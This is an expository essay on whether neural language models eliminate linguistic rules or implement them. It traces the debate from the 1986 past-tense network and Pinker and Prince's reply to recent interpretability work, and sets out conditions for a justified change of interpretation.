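# Do neural language models eliminate linguistic rules or implement them? Whether the change of interpretation is justified

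## Two ways to read a neural network that handles language

A linguistic rule is a general operation that applies to categories such as "subject" or "verb stem", whatever words fill them. For example, the rule "add -ed to the verb stem" covers *walk*, *jog* and any new verb. Until the 1980s, most researchers agreed that knowing a language means having such rules in one's head. Artificial neural networks then put this assumption in doubt, because they learn from examples and nobody writes rules into them.

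On the eliminative reading, a neural network's success with language shows that the explanation needs rules and symbols only as rough summaries of what the network does. On the competing implementational reading, the network succeeds because its units and connections implement a system of symbols and rules, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Both readings developed in a debate about the past tense of English verbs.

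### Grammars, networks and language models

A grammar is a set of rules that together generate the sentences of a language. Here is a very small one, for a corner of English:

```
1. Sentence       →  NounPhrase[n]  VerbPhrase[n]
2. NounPhrase[n]  →  the  Noun[n]
3. NounPhrase[n]  →  the  Noun[n]  to  NounPhrase[m]
4. VerbPhrase[n]  →  Verb[n]  missing
5. Noun[singular] →  key, cabinet      Noun[plural] →  keys, cabinets
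6. Verb[singular] →  is                Verb[plural] →  are
```

The arrow means "may consist of". The letters n and m each stand for "singular" or "plural", and each letter must keep the same value throughout a rule. To build "The keys to the cabinet are missing", we start with rule 1 and make n plural. Rule 3 expands the noun phrase into "the keys to" plus a second noun phrase, whose number, m, is chosen separately and is singular here. Rule 4 expands the verb phrase, where n is still plural, so the verb must be "are" whatever the number of "cabinet". Because rule 3 can be applied again to the noun phrase at its end, these few rules generate an unlimited number of sentences.

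The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes a neural network as many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Each unit holds a number, its activation. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and uses the total to set its own activation. Training sets the weights, which mainly determine what the network can do. In the most common method, researchers give the network an input, compare its output with the output they wanted, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat this many times.

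A language model takes the start of a sentence and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Today's models are neural networks with billions of weights, but the idea is older. In 1991 the psychologist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network on sentences from a 23-word vocabulary, in which a verb had to agree with a noun several words earlier, as in "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats … runs". The network received a copy of its own internal state along with each new word, which gave it a rudimentary memory. After intensive training, it activated only the grammatical continuations, even for sentences it had not been trained on.

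Researchers already disagreed about whether the network had thereby acquired a grammar. Steedman, in *Connectionist and Symbolic Representations of Language*, points out that such a memory holds fainter and fainter traces of earlier words, so it becomes less reliable with distance, whereas a grammatical rule has no such limit. He regards the network as a good approximation to the grammar up to some maximum sentence length, but denies that the grammar has emerged in it.

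### The past-tense network of 1986

Children learning English go through three stages with the past tense. At first they use a few past forms correctly, many of them irregular, such as *came* and *went*. Later they start to say *comed* or *camed*, and can also form the past tense of an invented verb, turning *rick* into *ricked*. Finally, they use the correct irregular forms again, alongside the regular pattern. The second stage had long served as evidence for rules, since children don't hear *comed* or *ricked* from adults.

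In 1986 the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that went through roughly the same sequence. It took the sound of a verb's root as input and gave the sound of a past form as output. A word is an ordered string of sounds, but a bank of on-off units has no order, so they cut each word into overlapping triples. *Came* becomes "boundary-k-a", "k-a-m" and "a-m-boundary", and a word's triples are nearly always enough to recover it. One unit for every possible triple would have required about two billion connections, so they let the units stand for triples of phonetic features, such as "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant", which *came* shares with many other words. The network had 460 of these feature units for input and 460 for output, with every input unit connected to every output unit. They also switched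 on some near-miss features for each word, to encourage generalisation from one verb to similar ones.

If $a_j$ is 1 when input unit $j$ is on and 0 when it is off, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that unit to output unit $i$, then output unit $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{net}_i=\sum_j a_j\,w_{ij}$$

and switches on with probability

$$p(a_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathrm{net}_i-\theta_i)/T}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the unit's threshold and $T$ sets how much chance enters. Learning used the correct past form as a teacher. If an output unit was off and should have been on, every weight from an active input unit to it went up by one step and its threshold went down by one. In the opposite case the changes ran the other way. A second network, which did no learning, turned the resulting jumble of active features into a pronounceable word.

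The toy network that Rumelhart and McClelland built first shows most clearly how a device like this can treat regular and irregular cases alike, with no component that switches between applying the rule and looking up the exception. It has eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1–3, one from 4–6 and one from 7–8. The "regular" output repeats the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so that 2-4-7 gives 2-4-8. One exception, 1-4-7, stays as it is. When trained on the exception and a single regular pair, the network handles both fairly well, as two unrelated facts. It is then trained on all eighteen patterns. Seventeen of them push the weights towards the swap, and after ten rounds the network wrongly swaps the exception too. Only when the regular patterns produce few errors do the remaining corrections build up the special connections from units 1 and 4 that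 the exception needs. After 500 rounds, nearly all the outputs are right.

The full simulation followed the same plan. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. From the eleventh round to about the thirtieth, regularised forms of the common irregular verbs were stronger than the correct ones, and after that the correct forms recovered. Performance on these verbs began to drop exactly when the researchers changed the mix of verbs. They conceded that the change was more abrupt than anything a child encounters, but thought the sudden growth of children's vocabularies made it a tolerable simplification.

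They then tested the network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It got over 90 percent of the output features right. Its candidate answers for the irregular verbs included *catched* and *digged*, and also *wept* and *clung*, which it can only have reached by analogy.

They concluded that one can explain how children acquire the past tense "without recourse to the notion of a 'rule' as anything more than a description". In their view, the child need not work out what the rules are, or even that there are any. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern arises from balls of wax pressing on one another. The process that makes the pattern contains no statement of the rule that describes it.

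Their stated target was only the view that rules are stored in the mind as explicit propositions that the speaker cannot consult. The claim that became famous, that nothing in the network corresponds to a rule, is stronger. They allowed that in one sense the whole network could count as "one large rule", although they did not think the description quite right.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

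In 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long reply, *On Language and Connectionism*. They treated the network as a serious theory of English verbs and of how children learn them, and concluded that it was wrong about both. Some of their objections matter much more than others to the question of rules.

Several objections concern the coding in triples. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight", which break up into the same set of triples, so the network cannot distinguish them. It would also learn to reverse every word, turning *pit* into *tip*, as easily as to leave it unchanged, though no human language forms words this way. These defects are real, but they belong to a particular way of representing order that Elman's network does not need, because it takes in one word after another. Pinker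 and Prince thought the coding was harder to avoid, since any network that turns a string into an unordered set of features will need something similar.

Another group concerns what a word is. *Ring* and *wring* sound the same but have different past forms, *rang* and *wrung*. A baseball player "flied out", not "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun *fly* and irregular past forms belong to verb roots. A network that receives only sounds cannot account for either fact. A rule system that received only sounds couldn't either, so these examples are chiefly evidence about the theory built into the inputs.

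The deepest objection is that the network has no variable. The regular rule applies to any stem, whatever it contains, whereas the network has only links between particular features of sound and particular features of the past form. Many languages form words by copying a whole stem, as in *dum-dum*. Pinker and Prince argued that this network could memorise instances but never learn "copy the stem", because nothing in it represents the stem as such. For the same reason, they expected it to falter on regular verbs that sound unlike those in its training data.

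The model did make errors, though how many depends on what counts as one. For six of the 72 unfamiliar regular verbs (*jump*, *pump*, *soak*, *warm*, *trail* and *glare*), it produced no answer above the threshold that Rumelhart and McClelland had set. For another 18 it produced at least one wrong answer, such as *membled* for *mailed*. Pinker and Prince count all 24 as failures, a third of the sample. But for 12 of the 18, including *mail*, the correct form was also above the threshold, so Rumelhart and McClelland could report the right form as a candidate for 60 of the 72. Adult speakers do better on either count, and all of them can give the past tense of *jump*. Rumelhart and McClelland preferred to compare the model with young children, who in a classic experiment gave the regular form for invented verbs only 51 percent of the time.

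Pinker and Prince sketched a learner that uses only rules, in reply to the claim that the network's great strength was its fit with children's development. From *tip/tipped* the learner records "add t after p", and from *walk/walked* "add t after k". Since the change is the same, it merges the two into one rule for the class of consonants that includes p and k, with a strength of 2. *Pace/paced* widens the rule to all voiceless consonants and raises its strength to 3. *Sing/sang* and *ring/rang* build up a rival rule, and the rules compete when a new verb arrives. Pinker and Prince did not offer this as a serious theory, but it shows that patterns in a theory made of rules can also strengthen with frequency and compete with each other. Those two features explain much of the network's imitation of children, so the imitation is not by itself evidence against rules.

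None of this proves that networks cannot learn the past tense. *Re: Pinker & Prince Reply* (Harnad, 1988) preserves a newsgroup exchange in which Pinker and Prince denied ever claiming that such networks could not learn the rule "in principle". Harnad reread their paper and still found it ambiguous on the point. Others built better past-tense networks in the following years, and a quarter of a century later Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate.

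### Elimination, implementation and a third option

A few paragraphs near the beginning of Pinker and Prince's paper may be its most lasting part. They observe that one cannot easily point to rules inside a network. This means little, they argue, because one cannot point to rules in the circuit diagram of a theorem-proving computer either. The important question is how the network's parts and states relate to those of a symbolic theory, and they distinguish three possibilities.

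Connectionism is the study of the mind using neural networks. In *implementational connectionism*, small networks carry out the elementary steps, such as matching an input against memory, and the connections between these networks have the same structure as the rules. Symbolic theories then survive largely intact, and the networks show how neural hardware can implement them.

In *eliminative connectionism*, no principled mapping of this kind exists. No state of the network corresponds to an intermediate step of the symbolic procedure, no stage of its development corresponds to the acquisition of a rule, and no pattern of damage corresponds to the loss of one. The symbolic account may still be useful for rough predictions. Pinker and Prince stress that this is very different from the relation between software and hardware, where the program and the description of the chips are both exact,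 at different levels.

The third possibility is called *revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism*. A network might contain separable states that have meanings and combine in lawful ways, and so should count as symbols. These might differ greatly from the symbols that linguists had proposed. Networks would then lead to discoveries about what the mind's symbols are, without implying that it has none.

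Pinker and Prince put the 1986 network mainly in this third class. They say that Rumelhart and McClelland took the network as support for elimination, but that one can extract an unorthodox linguistic theory from it, with triples of features as its basic symbols, and examine that theory like any other.

Later descriptions often leave out the third option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "radical" connectionists, who would remove symbolic processing from cognitive science, with implementational ones, and then describes hybrid systems that blur the distinction. A hybrid builds some conventional symbolic machinery into a network, whereas a revisionist network need not contain any. If elimination and implementation are the only options, evidence that a network has *some* meaningful internal structure can be mistaken for evidence for the rules in grammar books.

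### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In the same year the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued on more general grounds that networks offer no alternative to symbols. The argument of Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, turns on systematicity: whoever can process "dogs chase cats" can also process "cats chase dogs". One does not meet speakers who manage the first and are baffled by the second, as one might if people learned sentences singly from a phrase book. In outline it runs:

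1. Human thought and language are systematic.
2. This is no accident, and a theory of the mind must explain why the abilities come together.
3. Only a symbolic system explains it, that is, one whose representations have reusable parts ("dogs", "chase", "cats") and whose operations depend on how the parts are arranged.
4. A given network either realises such a system or does not.
5. If it does not, it leaves systematicity unexplained, and so fails as a theory of the mind.
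6. If it does, it merely implements a symbolic system, and the symbolic theory remains the theory of the mind.

Therefore no network is a rival to symbolic theories of the mind.

Under premise 5, a network without symbols could still behave systematically if training happened to give it both abilities. The objection would then be that training could just as well have given it one without the other, so its systematicity would be a coincidence.

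The argument depends mostly on premise 3. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists rejected premise 1, arguing that the supposed regularities were spurious. Others, such as Paul Smolensky, tried to build models that would explain systematicity without being symbolic in the classical sense. Steedman reports a 1994 experiment with a similar aim by Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder, who stored logical formulas as patterns of activation and trained a second network to turn each formula into an equivalent one. The second network worked on whole patterns without taking the formulas apart, and it handled some formulas in which familiar elements appeared in new positions. The result casts doubt on the word "only" in premise 3, although a critic questioned its statistical reliability and the range of cases was small.

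The third option in Pinker and Prince's list raises a difficulty for premise 6. A network with unfamiliar symbols would count as realising a symbolic system, and yet it need not be the system that anyone had written down, in which case "the symbolic theory" that survives is a new one. (Whether even a faithful implementation deserves the word "merely" is a separate quarrel.)

### One sentence, read both ways

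Suppose a language model receives the words "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a much higher probability than "is". This is correct, and a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would have favored "is".

On the implementational reading, something in the network has the same function as the letter n in the small grammar above. When "keys" arrives as the main noun of the subject, the network enters a state that represents "plural subject". It would enter the same state for "dogs" or for a plural noun that was rare in its training data. The network represents the number of "cabinet" separately, and when the verb is due, the plural-subject state raises the probability of "are".

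On the eliminative reading, the same weights contain no such state. Training on a vast quantity of text has left "keys" with a tendency to favour "are" along with thousands of other words. "Cabinet" somewhat favours "is", but the frame "the … to the …" shifts the balance back, and the combined effect favours "are". On this reading, Rule 1 describes the result but plays no part in producing it.

A revisionist might expect to find a meaningful state that the grammar does not mention, such as one for "several separate things under discussion". This state would cover "the keys", and also "the committee" for speakers who say "the committee are". There are also intermediate positions, such as limitivism, which holds that networks approach a symbol system in a limit but only approximate it in practice. The word "are" alone is consistent with all of these accounts, and even with a crude policy of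 agreeing with the first noun in the sentence, though that policy would fail on "Near the cabinets the key is missing".

All of these are claims about a network, and evidence about its behaviour and internal workings can settle them. How a person produces "The keys to the cabinet are missing" is a separate question. If researchers found the counterpart of n in a language model, they would have learned that training on text can produce one, but people might still handle agreement in some other way. If they found that the model produced correct agreement without a counterpart, they would have learned that correct agreement does not require one. That would undercut the argument that speakers *must* have the rule because nothing else could produce agreement, but speakers might still have it.

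In 1988, Pinker and Prince had no doubt that the past-tense network was a valuable demonstration of what such systems can do, but they asked separately whether it was an accurate model of children. Rumelhart and McClelland had tried to show that it was by comparing its mistakes with children's, round by round and verb class by verb class. Someone would have to make a similar comparison for a language model that chooses "are", and, as the little rule learner showed, even a good match might be one that a theory with rules can reproduce.

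## Whether the reading has changed, and what would justify the change

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland used a neural network to argue that children can learn the past tense without rules. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report that trained networks contain symbolic structure that nobody designed into them. The later claim doesn't necessarily reverse the earlier one, because the earlier claim was about children, the later one is about networks, and different people made them. Whether researchers have changed their reading depends on who made each claim, when they made it, and what it was about.

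### Statements that seem to eliminate rules

Perhaps the bluntest statement comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Hinton, in *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, a talk he gave in 2019, called machine translation "the final nail in the coffin" of symbolic AI, the project of programming computers with symbols and explicit rules. Translation should have suited symbolic AI perfectly, he argued, since symbols go in and symbols come out, and yet doing it well turned out to require "big vectors" in between. (A vector is a list of numbers, here the activations of a group of units.)

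Just before this, Hinton had said that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, "learn a whole lot of grammar" from data alone. He placed parts of speech in their early layers and what pronouns refer to in later ones. The two remarks are consistent if he was rejecting hand-written rules rather than grammar itself, which would fit his topic of how to build AI. But the same few minutes of the lecture could be quoted in support of either reading.

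Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, contrast two approaches to AI. In the "logic-inspired" approach, a symbol has no internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols. The "brain-inspired" approach represents each word as a vector, with similar vectors for similar words. If *Tuesday* and *Thursday* have nearly the same vector, they affect the rest of the network in nearly the same way, so what the network learns about one day carries over to the other. In a purely symbolic system, someone would have to state that the two are similar.

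The three do suggest that people reason mainly by this kind of analogy and that step-by-step logic developed much later. However, this passage is not about grammar, and someone who thinks that networks implement rules could accept all of it, because a cluster of similar vectors is a natural way for a network to implement a category such as "weekday" or "noun". The Next Web's *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (2021) summarised the article as a forecast that networks will overcome their shortcomings without help from symbolic AI, which is again a claim about engineering.

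At a symposium in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised purely statistical models of language. The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that probabilistic models are "our best tool" for representing facts about language, for processing it by computer and for understanding how people process it. (The essay is undated, but Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* mentions an earlier post about it from 31 May 2011.) Norvig's claim is broader than Hinton's because it also covers how people process language.

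But a probabilistic model can contain many rules. Norvig recommends probabilistic context-free grammars, among other models. These are like the small grammar for "The keys to the cabinet are missing", with a probability attached to each rule. Suppose that a noun phrase expands by rule 2 four times out of five and by rule 3 the rest of the time. The grammar still contains both rules, but it produces short noun phrases like "the key" more often than long ones like "the key to the cabinet". Chater and Manning (2006) had already reviewed models of this type, which they describe as "defined over traditional symbolic structures". Norvig agrees with Chomsky that a model that uses only the last few words must fail on "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment", once enough *ever*s separate the subject from the verb. He objects to grammars that sort sentences only into right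 and wrong.

Steven Piantadosi comes closer to the claim of 1986. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), he is among those who argue that the architectures of large language models provide our best theories of natural language. He asserts in the title of his 2024 article that modern language models "refute Chomsky's approach to language", and two critics answered with *Modern Language Models Refute Nothing*. His claim is about human language, but refuting Chomsky's approach would not by itself eliminate rules, because linguists have proposed many other grammars and a network could implement one of them.

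Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, quotes Norvig and Hinton as supporters of replacing grammars with statistical models, and uses the *Tuesday* and *Thursday* passage to classify deep networks as eliminative. These quotations support elimination much less clearly in their original contexts than they do together in Veres's paper.

### Statements that seem to find rules

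BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. In 2019 Ian Tenney and colleagues argued that it had rediscovered the classical pipeline, the order in which older language software worked: parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then aspects of meaning. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this the pipeline hypothesis and describe the evidence for it. Researchers trained probes, which are small models that predict a linguistic property from a network's internal vectors, and compared their accuracy across layers. The hypothesis is about the order in which kinds of information appear in one network. A network could carry information about nouns in its early layers without applying any rule to nouns.

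Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, uses the word "rules". He and his colleagues had tested LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and uses adjustable gates to control what it stores. The models chose the right verb form with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They also succeeded on nonsense such as "The carrot around the lions for the disasters … sings", where knowing what carrots usually do is no help. Baroni concludes that the models "must extract syntactic rules at a rather abstract level". This wording fits the view that models implement rules, but all the evidence is about behaviour, and by writing "must" Baroni assumes that only a rule could produce that behaviour.

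At the CUNY 2021 conference on sentence processing, someone asked Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist, whether the new architectures overcame Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to networks in a principled way or just performed so well that it no longer seemed to matter. Manning answered, in the discussion under *Natural Language Processing has been overrun by large neural language models!*, that Fodor and Pylyshyn had been wrong and that there were fairly convincing arguments against them even at the time. He added that attention, the mechanism through which each word in a transformer can draw on other words, gives a much more direct means of binding symbols than the feedforward networks of the 1980s had.

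In 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning joined a dispute over whether designers have to build symbol manipulation into a machine. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, they defend the view that machines and people can both learn it. This concedes less to symbols than it may seem to, because they write that the goal of deep learning is a system that uses symbols properly in the world and "isn't symbol manipulation inside the machine". They answer "probably not" to the question of whether to treat a network's vectors as discrete symbols. By analogy, a person who does long division on paper manipulates symbols, whether or not anything in the person's brain is a symbol.

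The descriptions from 2025 and 2026 deal more directly with what is inside the models. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that language models combine continuous processing with nearly symbolic parts, especially for word forms and sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues go further and conclude that such systems are no evidence that symbols can be eliminated from theories of advanced cognition. But they also reject the implementational view in favour of limitivism, because their symbolic approximations of the networks were usually very accurate but not perfect. The linguistics overview *Looking forward* (2025) still treats the relation between linguists' symbols and networks' numbers as an open question.

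So the researchers who seem to find rules are not adopting the implementational reading as Pinker and Prince defined it. Baroni infers rules from behaviour, Browning and LeCun doubt that the machine contains symbols, and both Boleda and McCoy et al. take intermediate positions.

### No one seems to have counted

A handful of quotations is not enough to support a claim about a whole field. There seems to be no survey that sorts papers by year and by whether they describe networks as eliminating rules or implementing them.

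Baroni's tallies come closest to a count of opinion in the field. In May 2021 he went through the 514 citations of a 2016 paper by Tal Linzen and colleagues, which had started much of the work on agreement in neural networks. Only six came from theoretical linguistics, and three of those were opinion pieces, including one by Linzen. Baroni also checked 37 theoretical linguistics papers from the front page of LingBuzz, a preprint archive, and found that none mentioned deep learning. His figures show how little one group of researchers read another, but not how many people held either view of rules. The claim that the field has changed its reading therefore rests on selected statements, and someone arguing otherwise could have selected others.

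The dates do not fit a simple before-and-after story either. In 2001 Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on simple artificial languages. One contained only strings in which some number of *a*s is followed by the same number of *b*s, such as *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*. To predict where a string ends, a network has to keep track of how many *a*s came first, and some of the network's units came to work as counters. Veres cites this work as a case of implementational connectionism, and it predates the pipeline claim about BERT by 18 years. Paul Smolensky proposed limitivism in 1988 and a method for encoding symbolic structures in vectors in 1990. He co-wrote the 2026 paper, which uses both ideas.

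Eliminative claims have also persisted. Piantadosi's article appeared five years after the work on BERT, and Veres still classed deep networks as eliminative in 2022. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) still uses the terms of the old dispute, calling the prospects for eliminative connectionism "bleak" and expecting more from the implementational kind.

### Three histories that could lie behind the record

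The first possibility is that people changed their minds. Showing this requires statements by the same person on the same subject at two different times. LeCun is the most promising case. In 2015 he, Bengio and Hinton ended an article in *Nature* by calling for new paradigms "to replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a Noema reply to Browning and LeCun, quotes this passage and complains of an "unacknowledged history" in which the three had hoped to banish symbol manipulation entirely.

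The complaint is, in effect, that the interpretation has drifted tacitly. This happens when researchers change an interpretation without stating their reasons, without withdrawing the earlier claim, or without keeping their terms fixed. It need not be dishonest, since a word's meaning can change too slowly for anyone to notice.

The charge against LeCun is only partly convincing. If "symbol manipulation" means a mechanism inside the machine, he wanted to replace it in 2015 and in 2022 still doubted that networks had it, so his view of the mechanism may not have changed. He did think in 2022 that networks could learn symbol manipulation as a kind of behaviour, but the sentence from 2015 does not deny that. He and Browning make clear that they mean behaviour, although they do not mention the earlier call to replace symbols.

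Other candidates are weaker. Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017) reprints a 2015 article in which Manning argued that grammatical categories are often graded, citing forms like *driving*, which can behave as a noun and a verb at once. He also credited Smolensky with work on how "basically categorical systems" can emerge in networks, which is close to what he said in 2021. Hinton made both kinds of remark in a single lecture. In June 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he presented his tiny language model from 1985 as a way to unify two apparently very different theories of meaning, which suggests continuity more than a change of mind. Norvig does report a change of mind. He switched to probabilities after about 14 years of trying to make language models work with logical rules, and says he saw nobody go the other way.

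A second possibility is that a different community grew up whose members had never held the eliminative view. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces two groups that study the inside of language models. One came from natural language processing, where researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in networks by 2016 and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, by 2018. The other came from research on image recognition. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this second group's work in 2020, and the group turned to language models in 2021. Its members compared their task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

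Researchers who entered the field this way had no earlier claim to withdraw. Their comparison also assumes that there is a program to recover, which affects how much weight to give their reports. As the community grew, the number of papers describing algorithms inside networks could have risen even if no experiment had favoured that reading over its rival. Saphra and Wiegreffe also document how the meaning of "mechanistic" drifted. The word at first implied a claim about causes, then came to cover any inspection of a network's insides, and finally became a label for anyone's work in the field.

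Or the question may have changed from how minds work to how networks work. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to explain how children learn the past tense. Davies and Khakzar describe a later period in which most work on interpreting deep networks explained particular outputs, for instance by finding which parts of an image most influenced its classification. Researchers then began to study what networks represent and which algorithms they carry out. Davies and Khakzar compare this to the 1960s, when psychologists stopped studying only behaviour and began to study mental representations. On this account, researchers often had no earlier answer to reverse, because those who explained outputs had not asked whether the networks contained rules.

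There is better evidence that a new community grew and that the question changed than that many researchers changed their minds. The first two probably happened together. Neither requires anyone to retract anything. If many informed people had reconsidered one question and reversed their answer, that would be some reason to think the new answer is right, but the apparent change of opinion is much weaker evidence if different people were answering a different question.

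### Three conditions for a warranted change

A change of reading can be justified even if nobody has bothered to justify it. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The old reading and the new one explain the same object.
2. "Implement" has the same meaning throughout.
3. The evidence is likelier if the new reading is true than if the old one is.

A discovery about BERT can weaken an argument for a claim about children, though it does not contradict the claim itself. Suppose someone argues that because a network forms past tenses without rules, children may do so too. If researchers then find rules in the network, the argument loses its premise. The statement by McCoy and colleagues is sound if we read it as removing a reason to eliminate symbols from theories of the mind.

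The term "neural network" also covers different architectures. Baroni found that 12 of the 13 relevant papers at the 2018 BlackboxNLP workshop studied LSTMs, while all nine relevant papers at the 2020 workshop studied transformers. None of the nine gave a linguistic reason for choosing transformers, and a few cited results on LSTMs as support while barely mentioning the difference in architecture.

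An experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, which Baroni describes, shows why this is risky. They trained four types of network on four examples: *aabaa* gives *b*, *bbabb* gives *a*, *aaaaa* gives *a*, and *bbbbb* gives *b*. These examples fit both "take the middle letter" and "take the third letter". They then tested the networks on *aaabaaa*, whose middle letter is *b* and whose third letter is *a*. Transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly preferred the middle letter, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks strongly preferred the third. Because the training was identical, this difference came from the architecture alone.

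**The same meaning.** Researchers have used several tests for whether a network is symbolic or implements symbols. One more comes from *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022), which classifies networks by whether their designers made use of a symbol system. A language model that has learned only from text gets a different verdict from each test:

| Source | What the network needs | Verdict on the language model |
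|---|---|---|
| Pinker and Prince | Parts and states that match those of the symbolic theory | Open until someone finds the match |
| *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* | A design based on knowledge of the symbol system | Fails, whatever it has learned |
| Browning and LeCun | The right symbol-using behaviour | Passes as far as it behaves correctly |
| Boleda | Small sub-units that are causally involved in handling a single linguistic construct | Passes for parts of grammar, on her review of the evidence |

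Boleda calls her criterion "near-symbolic" and does not claim that meeting it amounts to implementing rules. In the preprint of her paper, she admits that her definition is, "ironically, fuzzy". The risk is that readers will assume a model that passes her test also passes Pinker and Prince's.

One way to detect such a shift in the standard is to apply the newer test to the older network. Some of the on-off output units in the 1986 past-tense network stood for features of the ends of words, so the network had discrete parts that were causally involved in producing *-ed*. These units also helped to produce other endings, so one can dispute whether they handled a *single* construct. But if the network does pass, the best-known example used to argue that networks eliminate rules would now count as nearly symbolic because the standard has changed, without any new experiment.

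**Evidence that favours the new reading.** Let $I$ be the implementational reading of a particular network, $E$ the eliminative reading, and $S$ some observation. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two readings after the observation:

$$\frac{P(I\mid S)}{P(E\mid S)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(E)}\times\frac{P(S\mid I)}{P(S\mid E)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the observation favours $I$ over $E$. Good performance contributes little to it, since both readings predict success.

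A successful probe may not add much more evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a probe for "plural subject" succeeds with probability 0.9 if the network implements an agreement rule and 0.8 if it does not. The second number is high because any network that predicts "are" correctly has to carry information about the preceding nouns, and a probe may find this information whether or not a rule uses it. A success then multiplies the odds of implementation by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so someone who began at 50 percent should move to about 53 percent. A failure would have been more informative. Its probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, so it would have halved the odds and moved the same person down to about 33 percent.

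On these numbers, multiplying the odds by nine would take 19 independent successes, and probes of similar networks for similar properties are far from independent. A single observation would have the same effect if its probability were 0.9 on the implementational reading and 0.1 on the eliminative one. To find one, researchers have to look for results that are unlikely on the eliminative reading.

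Even a result like that can be misleading if people consider only two readings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives elimination, implementation and limitivism a probability of one third each, and that the observation has probability 0.1 on elimination and 0.9 on each of the other two. After the observation, elimination falls to about 5 percent, while implementation and limitivism rise to about 47 percent each. Someone who left out limitivism and started with the other two at 50 percent each would be 90 percent confident of implementation on the same evidence.

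## Fitting a rule and being guided by one

An agreement rule can describe a language model's choices perfectly and still play no part in producing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives a similar example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Equations from physics describe her movements correctly, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance. To define "implement", we have to say what a rule must do in a system besides describing its behavior.

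### Different grammars for the same sentences

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) distinguished behaviour that *fits* a rule from behaviour *guided* by one. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule correctly describes it. A rule guides behaviour when it is one of the behaviour's causes, and Quine thought this required the person to know the rule and be able to state it.

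Quine imagined two schools in Denmark. Boys in one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar that leans heavily on Latin, and boys in the other learn it from a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He assumed that both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, though he admitted that the real ones differ at some points. All the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's English, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the English of native speakers, though neither guides them.

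Quine calls two such grammars extensionally equivalent, and it is easy to construct a pair. The small grammar for "The keys to the cabinet are missing" began with the rule that a sentence consists of a NounPhrase[n] and a VerbPhrase[n], where n is singular or plural. We can replace this rule with two:

```
1a. Sentence  →  NounPhrase[singular]  VerbPhrase[singular]
1b. Sentence  →  NounPhrase[plural]    VerbPhrase[plural]
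```

If we write out rules 2 to 4 in the same way, ten rules replace four, and no letters are left to fill in. The new grammar generates the same sentences as the old one, but agreement, which was a single fact in the old grammar, is now two separate facts that happen to look alike.

Equivalent grammars can also divide the same sentence differently. One might split our example into "the keys to the cabinet" and "are missing", and another into "the keys to the cabinet are" and "missing". Quine considered asking native speakers which parts are real, but rejected the idea because we don't understand the question ourselves until we have a test for "real".

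However many verbs a language model gets right, we cannot tell from them which of these grammars, if any, it uses. Its behaviour can be evidence against a rule that predicts different sentences, such as one that makes the verb agree with the first noun, but it cannot distinguish between rules that predict the same sentences. Because every test is finite, a long enough list of memorised sentences would also fit the results.

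A language model's ability to recite the rule of subject-verb agreement doesn't show that the rule guides its choice of verbs, because whatever produces the recitation may have no influence on that choice.

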